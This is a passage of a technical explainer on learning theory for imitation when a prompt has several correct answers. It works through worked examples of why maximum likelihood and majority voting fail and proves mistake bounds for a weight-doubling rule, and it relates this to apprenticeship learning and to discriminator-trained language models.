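With a million candidates, 169 demonstrations are enough for this with 95 per cent confidence. If the demonstrator chooses unevenly but still gives each correct answer at least half as often as under even choice, 337 demonstrations are enough. With r₁₀ and r₁₁, step 1 fails because the b answers never appear, so r₁₀ can leave out ten of the eleven correct answers without being ruled out.

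In the other situation, which doesn't depend on the demonstrator, one consistent candidate accepts only answers that all the other consistent candidates also accept, so everything it accepts is correct whichever candidate is true. The strict r₀ is such a candidate, and so is the marker who passes only proofs by induction, as long as the other two markers pass all of those proofs. The list of r₁₀ is shorter than the list of r₁₁ but isn't contained in it, so r₁₀ is too strict about the b answers and too permissive about the a answers. Counting accepted answers can't distinguish a candidate like r₀ from one like r₁₀.

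The number of answers on a list is also somewhat arbitrary when answers are text. Suppose b₁ to b₁₀ are ten wordings of the same solution. A learner that treated them as one answer would give r₁₁ a list of length two, so r₁₁ would have likelihood (1/2)^m, far more than (1/10)^m. The learner would then favour the true candidate given the same demonstrations, even though which answers are correct had not changed.

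A learner that knows neither how the demonstrator chooses nor how the lists are nested has no such justification. Hanneke and colleagues' standard for learning from demonstrations requires a single number of examples to be enough for every demonstrator, including one who always shows y\*.

### The guarantee that remains

Joshi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the repaired method's chance of answering correctly. Let κ be the largest number of answers that any candidate accepts on any one prompt. With (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the chosen policy gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

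The true candidate accepts every demonstration, so its policy has a likelihood above 0. The chosen policy's likelihood is at least as high, so its candidate must be consistent too. The earlier elimination argument for overlapping lists covers every consistent candidate, so the rest follows.

Besides consistency, maximum likelihood guarantees that the product of the lengths of the chosen candidate's lists on the training prompts is no larger than the same product for the true lists. This rules out a candidate that accepts every answer, unless the true one is just as permissive on those prompts.

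The example with ten and eleven answers shows that the bound is nearly exact. There κ is 11, so the guaranteed probability is about 9.1 per cent, and the learner's actual accuracy is 10 per cent.

The guarantee is very weak for essays and proofs. Joshi and colleagues note that the number of acceptable essays grows exponentially with length if the wording can vary even slightly. A proof with 30 places where either of two phrases would do has 2³⁰ versions (more than a billion), so 1/κ is less than one in a billion. More demonstrations don't help, because they reduce ε and δ but leave κ unchanged.

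The bound covers the worst case, in which the two lists have a single answer in common. The policy's accuracy on a prompt is the share of its candidate's list that is correct. If both candidates accept a proof in any of its billion wordings, the overlap contains all of them, and the accuracy may be far higher than 1/κ. The guarantee doesn't measure how much higher. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a learner might use the overlap by generating answers repeatedly and finding out which are good, but they leave open how much feedback this would take.

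## Eleven correctness functions on which majority voting keeps failing

With one policy per candidate, maximum likelihood goes wrong because it settles on a single candidate and trusts that candidate's whole list. A more cautious learner can consult every member of the consistent set before it answers. Joshi and colleagues analyse two rules that do this:

- The *common-answer rule* gives an answer that every surviving candidate accepts, if there is one. If there is none, it gives an arbitrary answer.
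- The *majority rule* gives the answer that the largest number of survivors accept. A candidate that accepts several answers votes for all of them.

If all survivors vote for a particular answer, no other answer can get more votes. The majority rule therefore gives a common answer whenever one exists. It differs from the common-answer rule only in that it still gives a definite answer when no common answer exists.

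A learner using either rule would avoid the earlier failures and be right every time, because the strict r₀ and the permissive r₀₁ share the answer 0, and the lists of ten and eleven answers share y\*. The same idea appears in research on language generation, where a learner sees sentences from an unknown language and must produce new ones. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm that picks an unseen sentence from the intersection of all consistent languages whenever that intersection is infinite.

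### At most |R| − 1 mistakes

Joshi and colleagues count the learner's mistakes over a series of rounds. In each round, the learner receives a prompt, answers it, and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator. The learner is never told whether its own answer was correct. When the demonstrator's answer differs, it can't conclude that its own was wrong, because a prompt may have several correct answers. A bound on the number of mistakes has to hold for any order of prompts and any choice of correct demonstrations, including the least helpful ones.

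Both rules make at most |R| − 1 mistakes, by the same counting argument as in the example with four candidates. A rule can make a mistake only on an input where the surviving candidates share no answer, and any demonstration on that input removes at least one of the |R| − 1 false candidates.

So neither rule can keep failing forever, whereas maximum likelihood can. But with a million candidates, the bound allows 999,999 mistakes. One might hope the majority rule makes far fewer, since it takes many candidates to outvote the true one.

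### Five prompts and five wrong votes

Joshi and colleagues construct a class of correctness functions on which majority voting keeps failing. This version has eleven candidates, five prompts (P1 to P5) and two possible answers, 0 and 1. The true candidate, T, accepts only 1. The other ten accept 0 on every prompt. They form five pairs, and each pair rejects 1 on a different prompt and accepts it on the other four.

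| Candidates | on P1 | on P2 | on P3 | on P4 | on P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1, B1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A2, B2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A3, B3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A4, B4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| A5, B5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The learner meets the prompts in order. Since T is true, the demonstrator shows 1 every time.

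| Prompt | Survivors before the vote | Votes for 0 | Votes for 1 | Candidates voting for both | Removed by the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | A1, B1 |
| P2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | A2, B2 |
| P3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | A3, B3 |
| P4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | A4, B4 |
| P5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A5, B5 |

The majority picks 0 in all five rounds and is wrong each time. On each new prompt, T is the only remaining candidate that marks 0 as incorrect, while two mark 1 as incorrect, so 0 wins by one vote. By P5 the learner has seen the demonstrator choose 1 four times in a row, but the rule uses those demonstrations only to remove candidates.

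Five is also the most mistakes that majority voting can make with eleven candidates if no vote is tied. When the winning answer is wrong, T rejects it, so it is at least one vote short of unanimous. The demonstrated answer has fewer votes still, so at least two of the remaining candidates reject it and are eliminated. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least two of the ten false candidates, which limits the mistakes to five.

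The right answer loses these votes only because the candidates come in pairs. A1 and B1 behave identically on all five prompts, so they are different candidates only if they differ elsewhere, for example on a sixth prompt that never comes up. If the learner kept one member of each pair, it would have six candidates and every vote would be tied, at 5 to 5, then 4 to 4, and so on down to 1 to 1. A learner that broke ties in favour of 0 would still make five mistakes, which is |R| − 1. As in the example with four candidates, the majority depends on which candidates are on the list.

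Majority voting still fails if each candidate gets a single vote, split evenly among the answers it accepts. This might seem fairer than giving a permissive candidate two votes and T one. On P1, the eight candidates that accept both answers give each answer four votes. A1 and B1 add two votes for 0 and T adds one for 1, so 0 wins by 6 to 5. The later votes go 5 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1.

A simple learner makes at most one mistake on this class, whichever candidate is true. It gives an answer that all the remaining candidates accept when there is one, and otherwise answers 1. If T is true, this learner is never wrong. If one of the other ten is true, the learner can be wrong only on the prompt where that candidate rejects 1. The demonstrator then has to show 0, which removes T, and the remaining candidates all accept 0 on every prompt, so the learner makes no more mistakes. No deterministic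 learner can guarantee fewer, because Pour and colleagues prove that a guarantee of no mistakes is possible exactly when all the candidates share an answer on every prompt, and T and A1 share none on P1.

This learner follows the common-answer rule, with 1 as its "arbitrary" answer. The common-answer rule therefore fails on this class only if it chooses its arbitrary answers badly, as it does when it follows the majority. Always choosing 1 works only because of how this class is built, so it is not a general remedy.

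### Why the same vote works with one correct answer

When every prompt has a single correct answer, majority voting is a standard method called the *halving algorithm*, which *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) credits to Littlestone. It makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, so at most three with eleven candidates and 19 with a million.

Each candidate now votes for exactly one answer. If the winning answer is wrong, only the candidates that voted for the demonstrated answer remain. At least as many voted for the winning answer, and the two groups don't overlap, so at most half of the candidates remain. Eleven candidates become at most five after one mistake, at most two after a second and at most one after a third. That one is the true candidate, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

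When an input can have several correct answers, a candidate can vote for both the wrong answer and the demonstrated one. On P1, ten of the eleven candidates vote for 0 and nine vote for 1, so eight vote for both. Those eight help elect the wrong answer, 0, and remain after 1 is demonstrated. In the homework example, T is a strict marker who passes only full proofs. The others are lenient markers who also pass a page with just the final formula, but each of them would fail a full proof on one exercise. A demonstrated proof rules out only the two who would fail it on that exercise, and the other lenient markers stay and vote for the bare formula again. The wrong vote eliminates more than half of the remaining candidates only on P5, where none of them accepts both answers. In the single-answer problem, a wrong vote would always eliminate that many.

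In the single-answer problem, the learner can tell from the demonstration whether its own answer was correct, but here it can't. If someone told it after P1 that 0 was wrong, it could rule out all ten false candidates at once.

Such verdicts would restore the halving argument for every finite class. After a mistake, the only candidates left would be those that accept the demonstrated answer and reject the learner's. The learner's answer had at least as many votes as the demonstrated one, so the candidates that accept the learner's answer and reject the demonstrated one are at least as numerous as those left. All of these would be eliminated, so at most half of the candidates would remain. A reweighting rule achieves the same bound of log₂|R| mistakes without verdicts.

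### How many demonstrations the two rules need

The mistake bounds have counterparts for a learner that receives all its demonstrations at once, on randomly drawn prompts, and then answers new ones. Joshi and colleagues prove that for either rule,

m ≥ |R| · (log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε

demonstrations are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is |R| times the number that was enough when each prompt had one correct answer. For eleven candidates, an error of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to 594 demonstrations instead of 54.

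The extra factor comes from removing candidates one at a time. A prompt is *unsettled* if no answer to it is correct under all remaining candidates. The learner can be wrong only on unsettled prompts, and a settled prompt stays settled because candidates are never added.

1. Divide the demonstrations into |R| blocks of n = (log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε each.
2. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of prompts are unsettled when a block begins. The probability that no demonstration in the block falls on one of them is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most δ/|R|. If one does fall there, at least one candidate leaves during the block.
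3. Adding up over the blocks, the probability that any such block removes nobody is at most δ. Otherwise, at most |R| − 1 blocks can begin with more than a fraction ε unsettled, because only |R| − 1 candidates can leave.
4. So at least one of the |R| blocks begins with at most a fraction ε unsettled, and the fraction never rises again.

The learner can remove the factor log|R| by answering each new prompt with the version of its rule from a randomly chosen point in the training sequence. The number of demonstrations it needs is then proportional to (|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε, which still grows linearly with |R|.

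A better proof cannot remove this dependence for the majority rule. A larger version of the class above, with |R| candidates and about |R|/2 equally likely prompts, shows why. On a prompt the learner has not seen, both members of the pair that rejects 1 there have survived, so 0 wins by one vote and the learner is wrong. On a prompt it has seen, that pair has been eliminated and all the survivors accept 1. The learner's accuracy is therefore exactly the share of prompts that appeared in the training data, the same as that of a learner that memorises the demonstrations and gets everything else wrong.

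With 2,001 candidates there are 1,000 prompts. After 500 demonstrations, accuracy is at most 50 per cent, whichever prompts came up. Average accuracy reaches 90 per cent after about 2,300 demonstrations. If each prompt had one correct answer, 106 demonstrations would be enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence.

### What this means for a model with N parameters

N parameters of 32 bits each allow up to 2^(32N) candidates, so a bound proportional to |R| can grow exponentially with N. One parameter allows about 4.3 billion candidates. If each prompt has a single correct answer, 252 demonstrations are enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. On a class of this size built like the one above, the majority rule can be given more than a billion demonstrations and still be wrong at least half the time. Adding a second parameter raises the 252 to 474 and the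 billion to more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Joshi and colleagues call the linear dependence on |R| disappointing for this reason.

These figures describe the worst case. The correctness functions that a real network can represent need not be arranged like T and its rivals, and with a different arrangement the majority could be right much more often. There are also usually fewer distinct functions than settings of the weights, because many settings compute the same function. This doesn't necessarily help a majority vote. If the learner counted settings instead of functions, each function would get one vote for every setting that computes it, and a wrong answer could win only because of duplicates, as with A1 and B1.

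## A reweighting rule that learns from correct answers alone

Majority voting fails on the eleven candidates because the true one, T, has only one vote no matter how often the others outvote it. Joshi and colleagues instead give each candidate a weight and raise the weights of those that reject the learner's answer. This cuts the maximum number of mistakes from |R| − 1 to log₂|R|.

Every candidate starts with weight 1. In each round the learner takes four steps:

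1. For each possible answer to the prompt, it adds up the weights of the candidates that accept that answer. It gives the answer with the largest total.
2. It sees the demonstrated answer.
3. It sets to 0 the weight of every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer.
4. It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

Step 3 is the familiar elimination, and step 4 is new. In step 4, the learner doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects its answer, even though it never finds out whether the answer was wrong and the candidate may be too strict. If the learner gave the demonstrated answer, no remaining candidate rejects it, so step 4 changes nothing.

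An answer that all the remaining candidates accept still gets the largest possible total, so the learner gives a safe answer whenever there is one, as it did under majority voting.

At first, no answer is safe across all eleven candidates. T accepts only 1. The other ten all accept 0, but they form five pairs, and both members of each pair reject 1 on one prompt. The demonstrator always shows 1.

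| Prompt | Weight of T | Total for 0 | Total for 1 | Learner's answer | Weight of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 (wrong) | 11 |
| P2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 (wrong) | 10 |
| P3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| P5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

On P1 the vote is 10 to 9 for the wrong answer, as it was under majority voting. The demonstration then removes A1 and B1. Of the nine candidates left, only T rejects 0, so only T's weight doubles. This produces a tie on P2, and the table shows the worst case, in which the learner picks the wrong answer. T's weight then rises to 4, and the answer 1 wins the remaining votes. The learner makes two mistakes, compared with five under majority voting.

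Breaking the tie in favour of 1 would have left T at weight 2 and led to another 6–6 tie on P3. The learner can break only one of these ties wrongly, because a mistake raises T's weight to 4, which decides all later votes. It therefore makes at most two mistakes on this sequence.

### Why the number of mistakes is at most log₂|R|

The proof tracks the total weight of all the candidates. In any round, the candidates fall into four groups:

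| Group's total weight | Accepts the demonstrated answer | Accepts the learner's answer | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | doubles |
| b | yes | yes | stays the same |
| c | no | yes | falls to 0 |
| d | no | no | falls to 0 |

1. The learner's answer had a total of b + c, and the demonstrated answer had a + b. The learner chose the larger, so c is at least a.
2. After the update, the total weight is 2a + b. Since a is at most c, this is at most a + b + c, so the total never rises. It started at |R| and stays at or below |R|.
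3. The true candidate accepts every demonstrated answer, so the learner never removes it. When the learner makes a mistake, the true candidate is in the first group and its weight doubles. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M.
4. One candidate cannot weigh more than all of them together. So 2^M ≤ |R|, which means M ≤ log₂|R|.

On P1, for example, a is 1 (T), b is 8, c is 2 (A1 and B1) and d is 0, so the total falls from 11 to 10. With eleven candidates, the bound allows three mistakes.

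The first step also explains why the rule doubles weights. The third group must lose at least as much weight as the first group gains, and the learner knows only that c is at least a. Doubling adds a to the first group's weight, but tripling would add 2a, which could exceed c.

Joshi and colleagues show that no deterministic learner can improve on this bound for every class, even when each prompt has one correct answer. Take 20 prompts with two possible answers each, and let R contain all 2²⁰ ways of marking one answer per prompt as correct. On each prompt, the demonstrator can show the answer the learner did not give, and some candidate in R will still fit everything shown. The learner is then wrong 20 times, which equals log₂|R|.

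### From a sequence of rounds to a policy

A limit on mistakes in a sequence does not yet give a policy for new prompts. The weights change as the learner goes through m demonstrations, so it uses up to m different policies. Joshi and colleagues keep all of them. For each new prompt, the learner picks one of the m rounds at random and answers by weighted vote, using the weights from the start of that round.

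This works because each training prompt was new when it arrived. The weights at the start of round t depend only on the first t − 1 demonstrations, and prompt t is drawn independently from D, so the chance of a mistake in round t equals the error of that round's policy on a new prompt. Averaged over all rounds and all possible samples, this error is the expected number of mistakes divided by m, which is at most log₂|R|/m. With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million) and 400 demonstrations, the average error is at most 5 per cent.

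A particular sample can be worse than average. Joshi and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

For |R| = 2²⁰ and δ = 0.05, the natural logarithms log|R| and log(2/δ) are 13.86 and 3.69, so the numerator is 221.8 + 44.3 ≈ 266. Keeping the error to at most 5 per cent then takes 266 / 0.05, or about 5,300 demonstrations. The guarantee for majority voting would require about 354 million. If every prompt had one correct answer, 338 would be enough.

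The constants 16 and 12 are larger than necessary, partly because the theorem also covers graded rewards. Restricting the argument to the doubling rule and a single true function gives (2 log₂|R| + 4 log(1/δ))/m, which lowers the number of demonstrations needed to about 1,040. The dependence on |R| matters more than the constants. In the general bound, doubling the number of candidates adds about 222 demonstrations at this error level, and another 32-bit parameter adds about 7,100. The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones, so it is the same for a problem with a billion correct wordings as for one with two. The guarantee for maximum likelihood with one policy per candidate, in contrast, shrank as the lists grew.

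The prompts have to be independent draws, but the demonstrator can choose each answer after seeing everything that has happened so far, including the learner's own answers.

The reweighting rule works for every small R, so it also covers the case where maximum likelihood succeeds, which is a small class of demonstrators who are always correct. Its guarantee there is weaker by a constant factor. For a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, its error bound is about 0.27, compared with 0.105 for maximum likelihood.

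### Demonstrators who make mistakes

One wrong demonstration can ruin the doubling rule. If the demonstrator shows 0 on P1 by mistake, the learner permanently removes T, because T rejects 0. Every remaining candidate accepts 0 on every prompt, so the learner answers 0 from then on, which is always wrong.

Joshi and colleagues therefore also give a softer update, which lowers weights without setting them to 0. It works for graded rewards too. Let r_max(x) be the highest grade that candidate r gives to any answer to x, let ŷ be the learner's answer and let y be the demonstrated one. The learner multiplies the weight of r by

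(1 + γ)^(r_max(x) − r(x, ŷ)) · (1 − γ)^(r_max(x) − r(x, y)).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the learner adjusts the weights. With γ = 1 and answers that are simply right or wrong, this is the doubling rule. With γ = 1/2, a candidate's weight is multiplied by 1.5 if it rejects only the learner's answer and by 0.5 if it rejects only the demonstrated one. If a candidate grades its best answer 1, the learner's answer 0.4 and the demonstrated answer 0.8, the same γ multiplies its weight by 1.5^0.6 × 0.5^0.2, an increase of about 11 per cent.

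After the same slip on P1, the softer rule with γ = 1/2 multiplies T's weight by 0.75, so T remains a candidate. If the demonstrator then shows 1 on the other prompts, the learner is wrong on the first four prompts and right from the fifth on.

The bound on mistakes becomes a bound on *shortfall*, the total grade lost compared with giving the best answer in every round. For γ up to 1/2, and for every candidate r,

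learner's shortfall ≤ (1 + 2γ) · demonstrator's shortfall + log₂|R| / γ.

A small γ helps only when the demonstrator is poor. With 2²⁰ candidates and a demonstrator that makes 10 mistakes, reducing γ from 1/2 to 0.01 raises the bound from 60 to 2,010. If the demonstrator makes 10,000 mistakes, the same change lowers the bound from 20,040 to 12,200.

For fresh prompts, the learner sets γ using a limit Δ on how far the demonstrator's value falls below the best possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value is then below the demonstrator's by at most

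2 √(6Δ (8 log|R| + 6 log(2/δ)) / m) + (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

The table shows how many demonstrations the learner needs to come within 5 percentage points of the demonstrator, again with 2²⁰ candidates and 95 per cent confidence.

| Limit on the demonstrator's error | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5,300 |
| 1% | about 22,000 |
| 10% | about 138,000 |
| none | about 1.3 million |

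Halving the permitted gap doubles the number of demonstrations needed when the demonstrator is perfect, but roughly quadruples it when there is no limit on the demonstrator's error, because the square-root term then dominates. Chakraborty and Ma find that no learner that gives one answer per prompt can improve on this slower rate in the worst case.

The learner can also do better than its demonstrator. If each prompt has an answer that every candidate accepts, the weighted vote always picks such an answer, even when half the demonstrations are wrong.

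### Good under every remaining candidate

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), a theory paper on predicting sequences, restates the doubling rule with a counter for each surviving candidate. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by one whenever that candidate rejects the learner's answer, and the candidate's weight is 2 to the power of its counter. This version makes it easier to see that the rule does not work by finding the true correctness function.

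Each candidate's counter is the number of mistakes the learner has made if that candidate is the true one. No weight can exceed |R|, so no surviving candidate's counter can exceed log₂|R|. This bound applies to the learner's actual number of mistakes, which is the true candidate's counter, even if the learner hasn't identified that candidate.

Suppose A3 is true instead of T. A3 accepts both answers on every prompt except P3, where it accepts only 0. The demonstrator may still show 1 on P1 and P2, in which case the learner does what it did before. It answers 0 both times, which is now correct, and raises T to weight 4. On P3 it answers 1 and is wrong. The demonstrator has to show 0, which removes T and doubles the weights of A3 and B3. All the remaining candidates accept 0 on every prompt, so the learner makes no more mistakes. It makes only one mistake in total, even though it gave a false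 candidate four times the weight of any other. It never identifies which of A3 and B3 is true.

This separates the rule from two older ways of learning from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator, but a small class R does not make this possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, then finds a policy that scores well under it.

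Recovering the reward function from demonstrations alone is difficult for the same reason as choosing among the correctness functions consistent with the observed answers. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) mentions the well-known extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any expert's demonstrations. It corresponds to a correctness function that accepts every answer. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a small class of correctness functions is enough for answering well but not for inverse reinforcement learning.

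In each round, the reweighting rule grades each answer by the share of the total weight on candidates that accept it. These grades act something like a reward function. On P3 in the first run, answer 1 gets 8/10 and answer 0 gets 6/10. No single candidate gives these grades, and they change from round to round. The learner uses them to choose its next answer, then shifts weight towards candidates that distinguish the demonstrator's answer from the learner's. Joshi and colleagues call this loop of discriminating and planning *reward hedging*.

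### Where the method comes from

The loop predates its use for questions and answers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a computer to learn tasks such as highway driving, where an expert can show what to do but can't write down how to trade off speed, distance and lane changes. Copying the expert's path would not work because the traffic is different each time. They call this problem *apprenticeship learning*.

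They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The weights are unknown. The value of a policy then depends only on how much of each feature it collects on average. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the feature weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
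2. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

The algorithm stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a margin above ε. A suitable random mixture of the listed policies then performs within ε of the expert under every reward of the assumed form, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function and that the guarantee doesn't require it to.

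Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this loop into a game between two players. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the feature weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. If μ(ψ) lists the average features that policy ψ collects and μ_E lists the expert's, the apprentice looks for the ψ that achieves

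max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

This value is never negative, because for any fixed w the apprentice could do at least as well as the expert by using the best policy for that w, and the order of the two choices does not affect the value of such a game. The value can be positive because Syed and Schapire assume that every feature is good to have, so an apprentice that collects more of every feature than the expert is better whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method aims to match the expert's features, so it reproduces the expert's results whether they are good or poor.

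To solve the game, Syed and Schapire give each feature a weight. After every round, they multiply the weights by factors that shift weight towards features on which the apprentice lags behind the expert. At the end, they return a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the older method.

Joshi and colleagues show how this work corresponds to their own. If each candidate correctness function is treated as one feature, k equals |R| and the weights on features become weights on candidates. They believe the older analysis would then give a guarantee that also depends on log|R|, but scales with 1/ε² even for a perfect demonstrator. The older algorithm also goes through the data again in every round to estimate how well the current policy does under every candidate, while the reweighting rule processes each demonstration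 once.

They make a similar comparison with a 2025 method by Moulin and colleagues, which adjusts the probabilities of policies instead of the weights of reward functions. They estimate that this method would need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε⁴ and to the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For text, that logarithm grows with the length of the answer.

### What the rule costs to run

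A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate and checks every candidate in every round. Each weight takes little memory, since with 2²⁰ candidates no counter goes above 20 and five bits are enough. The rule needs few demonstrations even for a large class, but its running time and total memory grow in proportion to |R|, and so exponentially with the number of parameters. For text answers, the learner also has to find the answer with the largest weighted vote among all possible texts.

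To answer new prompts, the learner must either store the weights from every round or rerun the rule on the first t demonstrations each time it draws t.

The resulting policy may also match no single candidate. In the run on P1 to P5, the first round's weights give 0 on every prompt. The second round's weights give 1 on P1 and, with ties broken badly, 0 elsewhere. The weights from the last three rounds give 1 everywhere. The mixture therefore answers 1 with probability 4/5 on P1 and 3/5 on the other prompts, and otherwise answers 0. T rejects the 0s, and each of the other ten candidates rejects 1 on some prompt, so no candidate accepts everything the policy might answer. The mixture is right 64 per cent of the time on these five prompts, while the last round's weights alone are right every time. The share of bad early rounds shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the mistake bound doesn't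 identify which rounds are bad, so the learner can't safely drop the early ones.

Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a learner can reach the same sample complexity with a policy that fits some candidate, or with one that doesn't randomise. The common-answer rule can produce both kinds of policy, but in the worst case it needs far more demonstrations.

### Attempts with language models

Joshi and colleagues expect that someone could find a practical approximation of the rule for fine-tuning language models, but they don't offer one. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the reweighting rule, or a direct approximation of it, on a language model. Its uses so far are theoretical. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues translate language generation into this setting and reuse the mistake bound.

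The closest practical method uses the same loop of discriminating and planning, but without the weights. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together on prompts with reference answers. One model, the judge, estimates the probability that an answer comes from the reference set rather than from the other model, the generator. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, with the judge's estimate as its only reward. Neither model receives labels showing whether generated answers are correct.

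Bou and colleagues tested this on tasks with an exact checker, which their method used only for evaluation. In four-digit multiplication, the generator matched one trained with the checker's verdicts when the judge had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Another task asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and can have several correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning reached about 45 per cent on this task. With a judge of 32 billion parameters, the generator overtook both versions trained with the checker after 4,000 training steps, though it was trained for longer than those versions.

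These results show that a learned discriminator can supply a useful reward from correct answers alone. However, while a candidate correctness function rejects only the answers it defines as wrong, this judge can mark an answer down for anything that distinguishes it from the references, such as its length or formatting. If both 0 and 1 are correct and the demonstrator always shows 0, the judge learns to penalise 1. The generator therefore learns to resemble the references. Bou and colleagues argue that such cues become less useful as the generator picks them up, which pushes a capable judge towards deeper properties of the answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same kind of training as a contest in which a reward model separates expert answers from generated ones, while the policy learns to mimic the expert as closely as possible.

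*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) takes another approach to reducing the computation. It calls the method of Joshi and colleagues "generally computationally intractable" and returns to modelling the demonstrator, adding a penalty to the usual log-loss. The penalty in the theory approximates the number of different answers a policy might give to a prompt, while the one used in practice is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Across mathematics and programming benchmarks, the penalty consistently raised the share of answers that passed the checker.

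This is a preference for short lists, and its guarantee requires an assumption that the reweighting rule does not need. Every policy in the class, including the demonstrator's, must give each answer either probability 0 or probability at least some fixed η. The number of demonstrations in the bound grows with 1/η². If a policy can write a proof in 2³⁰ different wordings, at least one wording has probability 2⁻³⁰ or less, so 1/η² is at least 10¹⁸.

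## A demonstrator who never shows the informative answer

The reweighting rule makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, so it works well when the class stays small. But when a class grows with the number of prompts, there may be no learner that can succeed from demonstrations alone. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a class in which the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, and every candidate accepts exactly two of them on each prompt.

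All the candidates but one accept 1 on every prompt, along with either 2 or 3. The choice between 2 and 3 can vary from prompt to prompt, and the class contains a candidate for every possible pattern of choices. These are the *ordinary* candidates. The exception, g, accepts 2 and 3 on every prompt but never 1.

| Candidate | on p | on q | on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary candidate | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
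| another ordinary candidate | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| g | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

If the demonstrator ever shows 1, the learner can eliminate g and safely answer 1 from then on, because all the ordinary candidates accept it. If the demonstrator shows 2 and later 3 on the same prompt, only g remains. But a demonstrator might never show 1 and might always give the same answer to the same prompt. In that case, g and some ordinary candidate will both fit the demonstrations, however many prompts they cover. For example, (p, 2), (q, 3) and (s, 2) fit both g and the ordinary candidate in the top row.

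In the homework example, 1 could be a proof by induction, 2 an algebraic proof and 3 a picture. A student whose textbook contains no proofs by induction can't tell from it whether the marker would accept one.

### What each answer to a new prompt risks

The table shows how often different policies are wrong on prompts the learner hasn't seen.

| Policy on new prompts | Error if g is true | Error if an ordinary candidate is true |
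|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 100% | 0% |
| always 2 | 0% | up to 100% |
| 2 or 3, by a coin flip | 0% | 50% |
| 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability | 33% | 33% |

No learner can guarantee an error below 1/3 on new prompts. Suppose g is true with probability 1/3, and otherwise the truth is an ordinary candidate, chosen by flipping a coin on each prompt to decide between 2 and 3. In both cases the demonstrator's answers are coin flips between 2 and 3, so the probability of g stays at 1/3 after seeing the data. On a new prompt, the correct answers are {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}, with probability 1/3 each. Each answer is missing from one of these sets, so it is wrong with probability 1/3.

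The learner can still repeat the demonstrated answer on prompts it has seen. With N equally likely prompts and m demonstrations, its average error is at least

(1/3) · (1 − 1/N)^m.

A learner that memorises the demonstrations and picks at random from 1, 2 and 3 on all other prompts has exactly this error. With 1,000 prompts, the error is about 30 per cent after 100 demonstrations and 12 per cent after 1,000. With a million prompts, it is still about 33 per cent after 1,000 demonstrations.

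This failure is worse than the one with the strict r₀ and the permissive r₀₁. In that case, maximum likelihood could fail, but another learner was always right. Here, the data lack information that any learner would need.

### Why the logarithmic bound still holds

There are 2^N ordinary candidates on N prompts, so the class has 2^N + 1 members. The logarithmic bound therefore allows N mistakes, no better than memorising, which makes at most one mistake per prompt.

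For randomly drawn prompts, the bound on the average error is about N/m. It falls below 1/3 only after 3N demonstrations, by which time the learner has seen about 95 per cent of the prompts. The bound is correct for every N, but the number of demonstrations needed to bring it below 1/3 grows in proportion to N.

A little information of another kind would solve the problem. If someone tells the learner whether 1 is correct on a single prompt, the learner can get every later prompt right by answering 1 if 1 was correct and 2 if it wasn't. The full list of correct answers to one prompt would work just as well.

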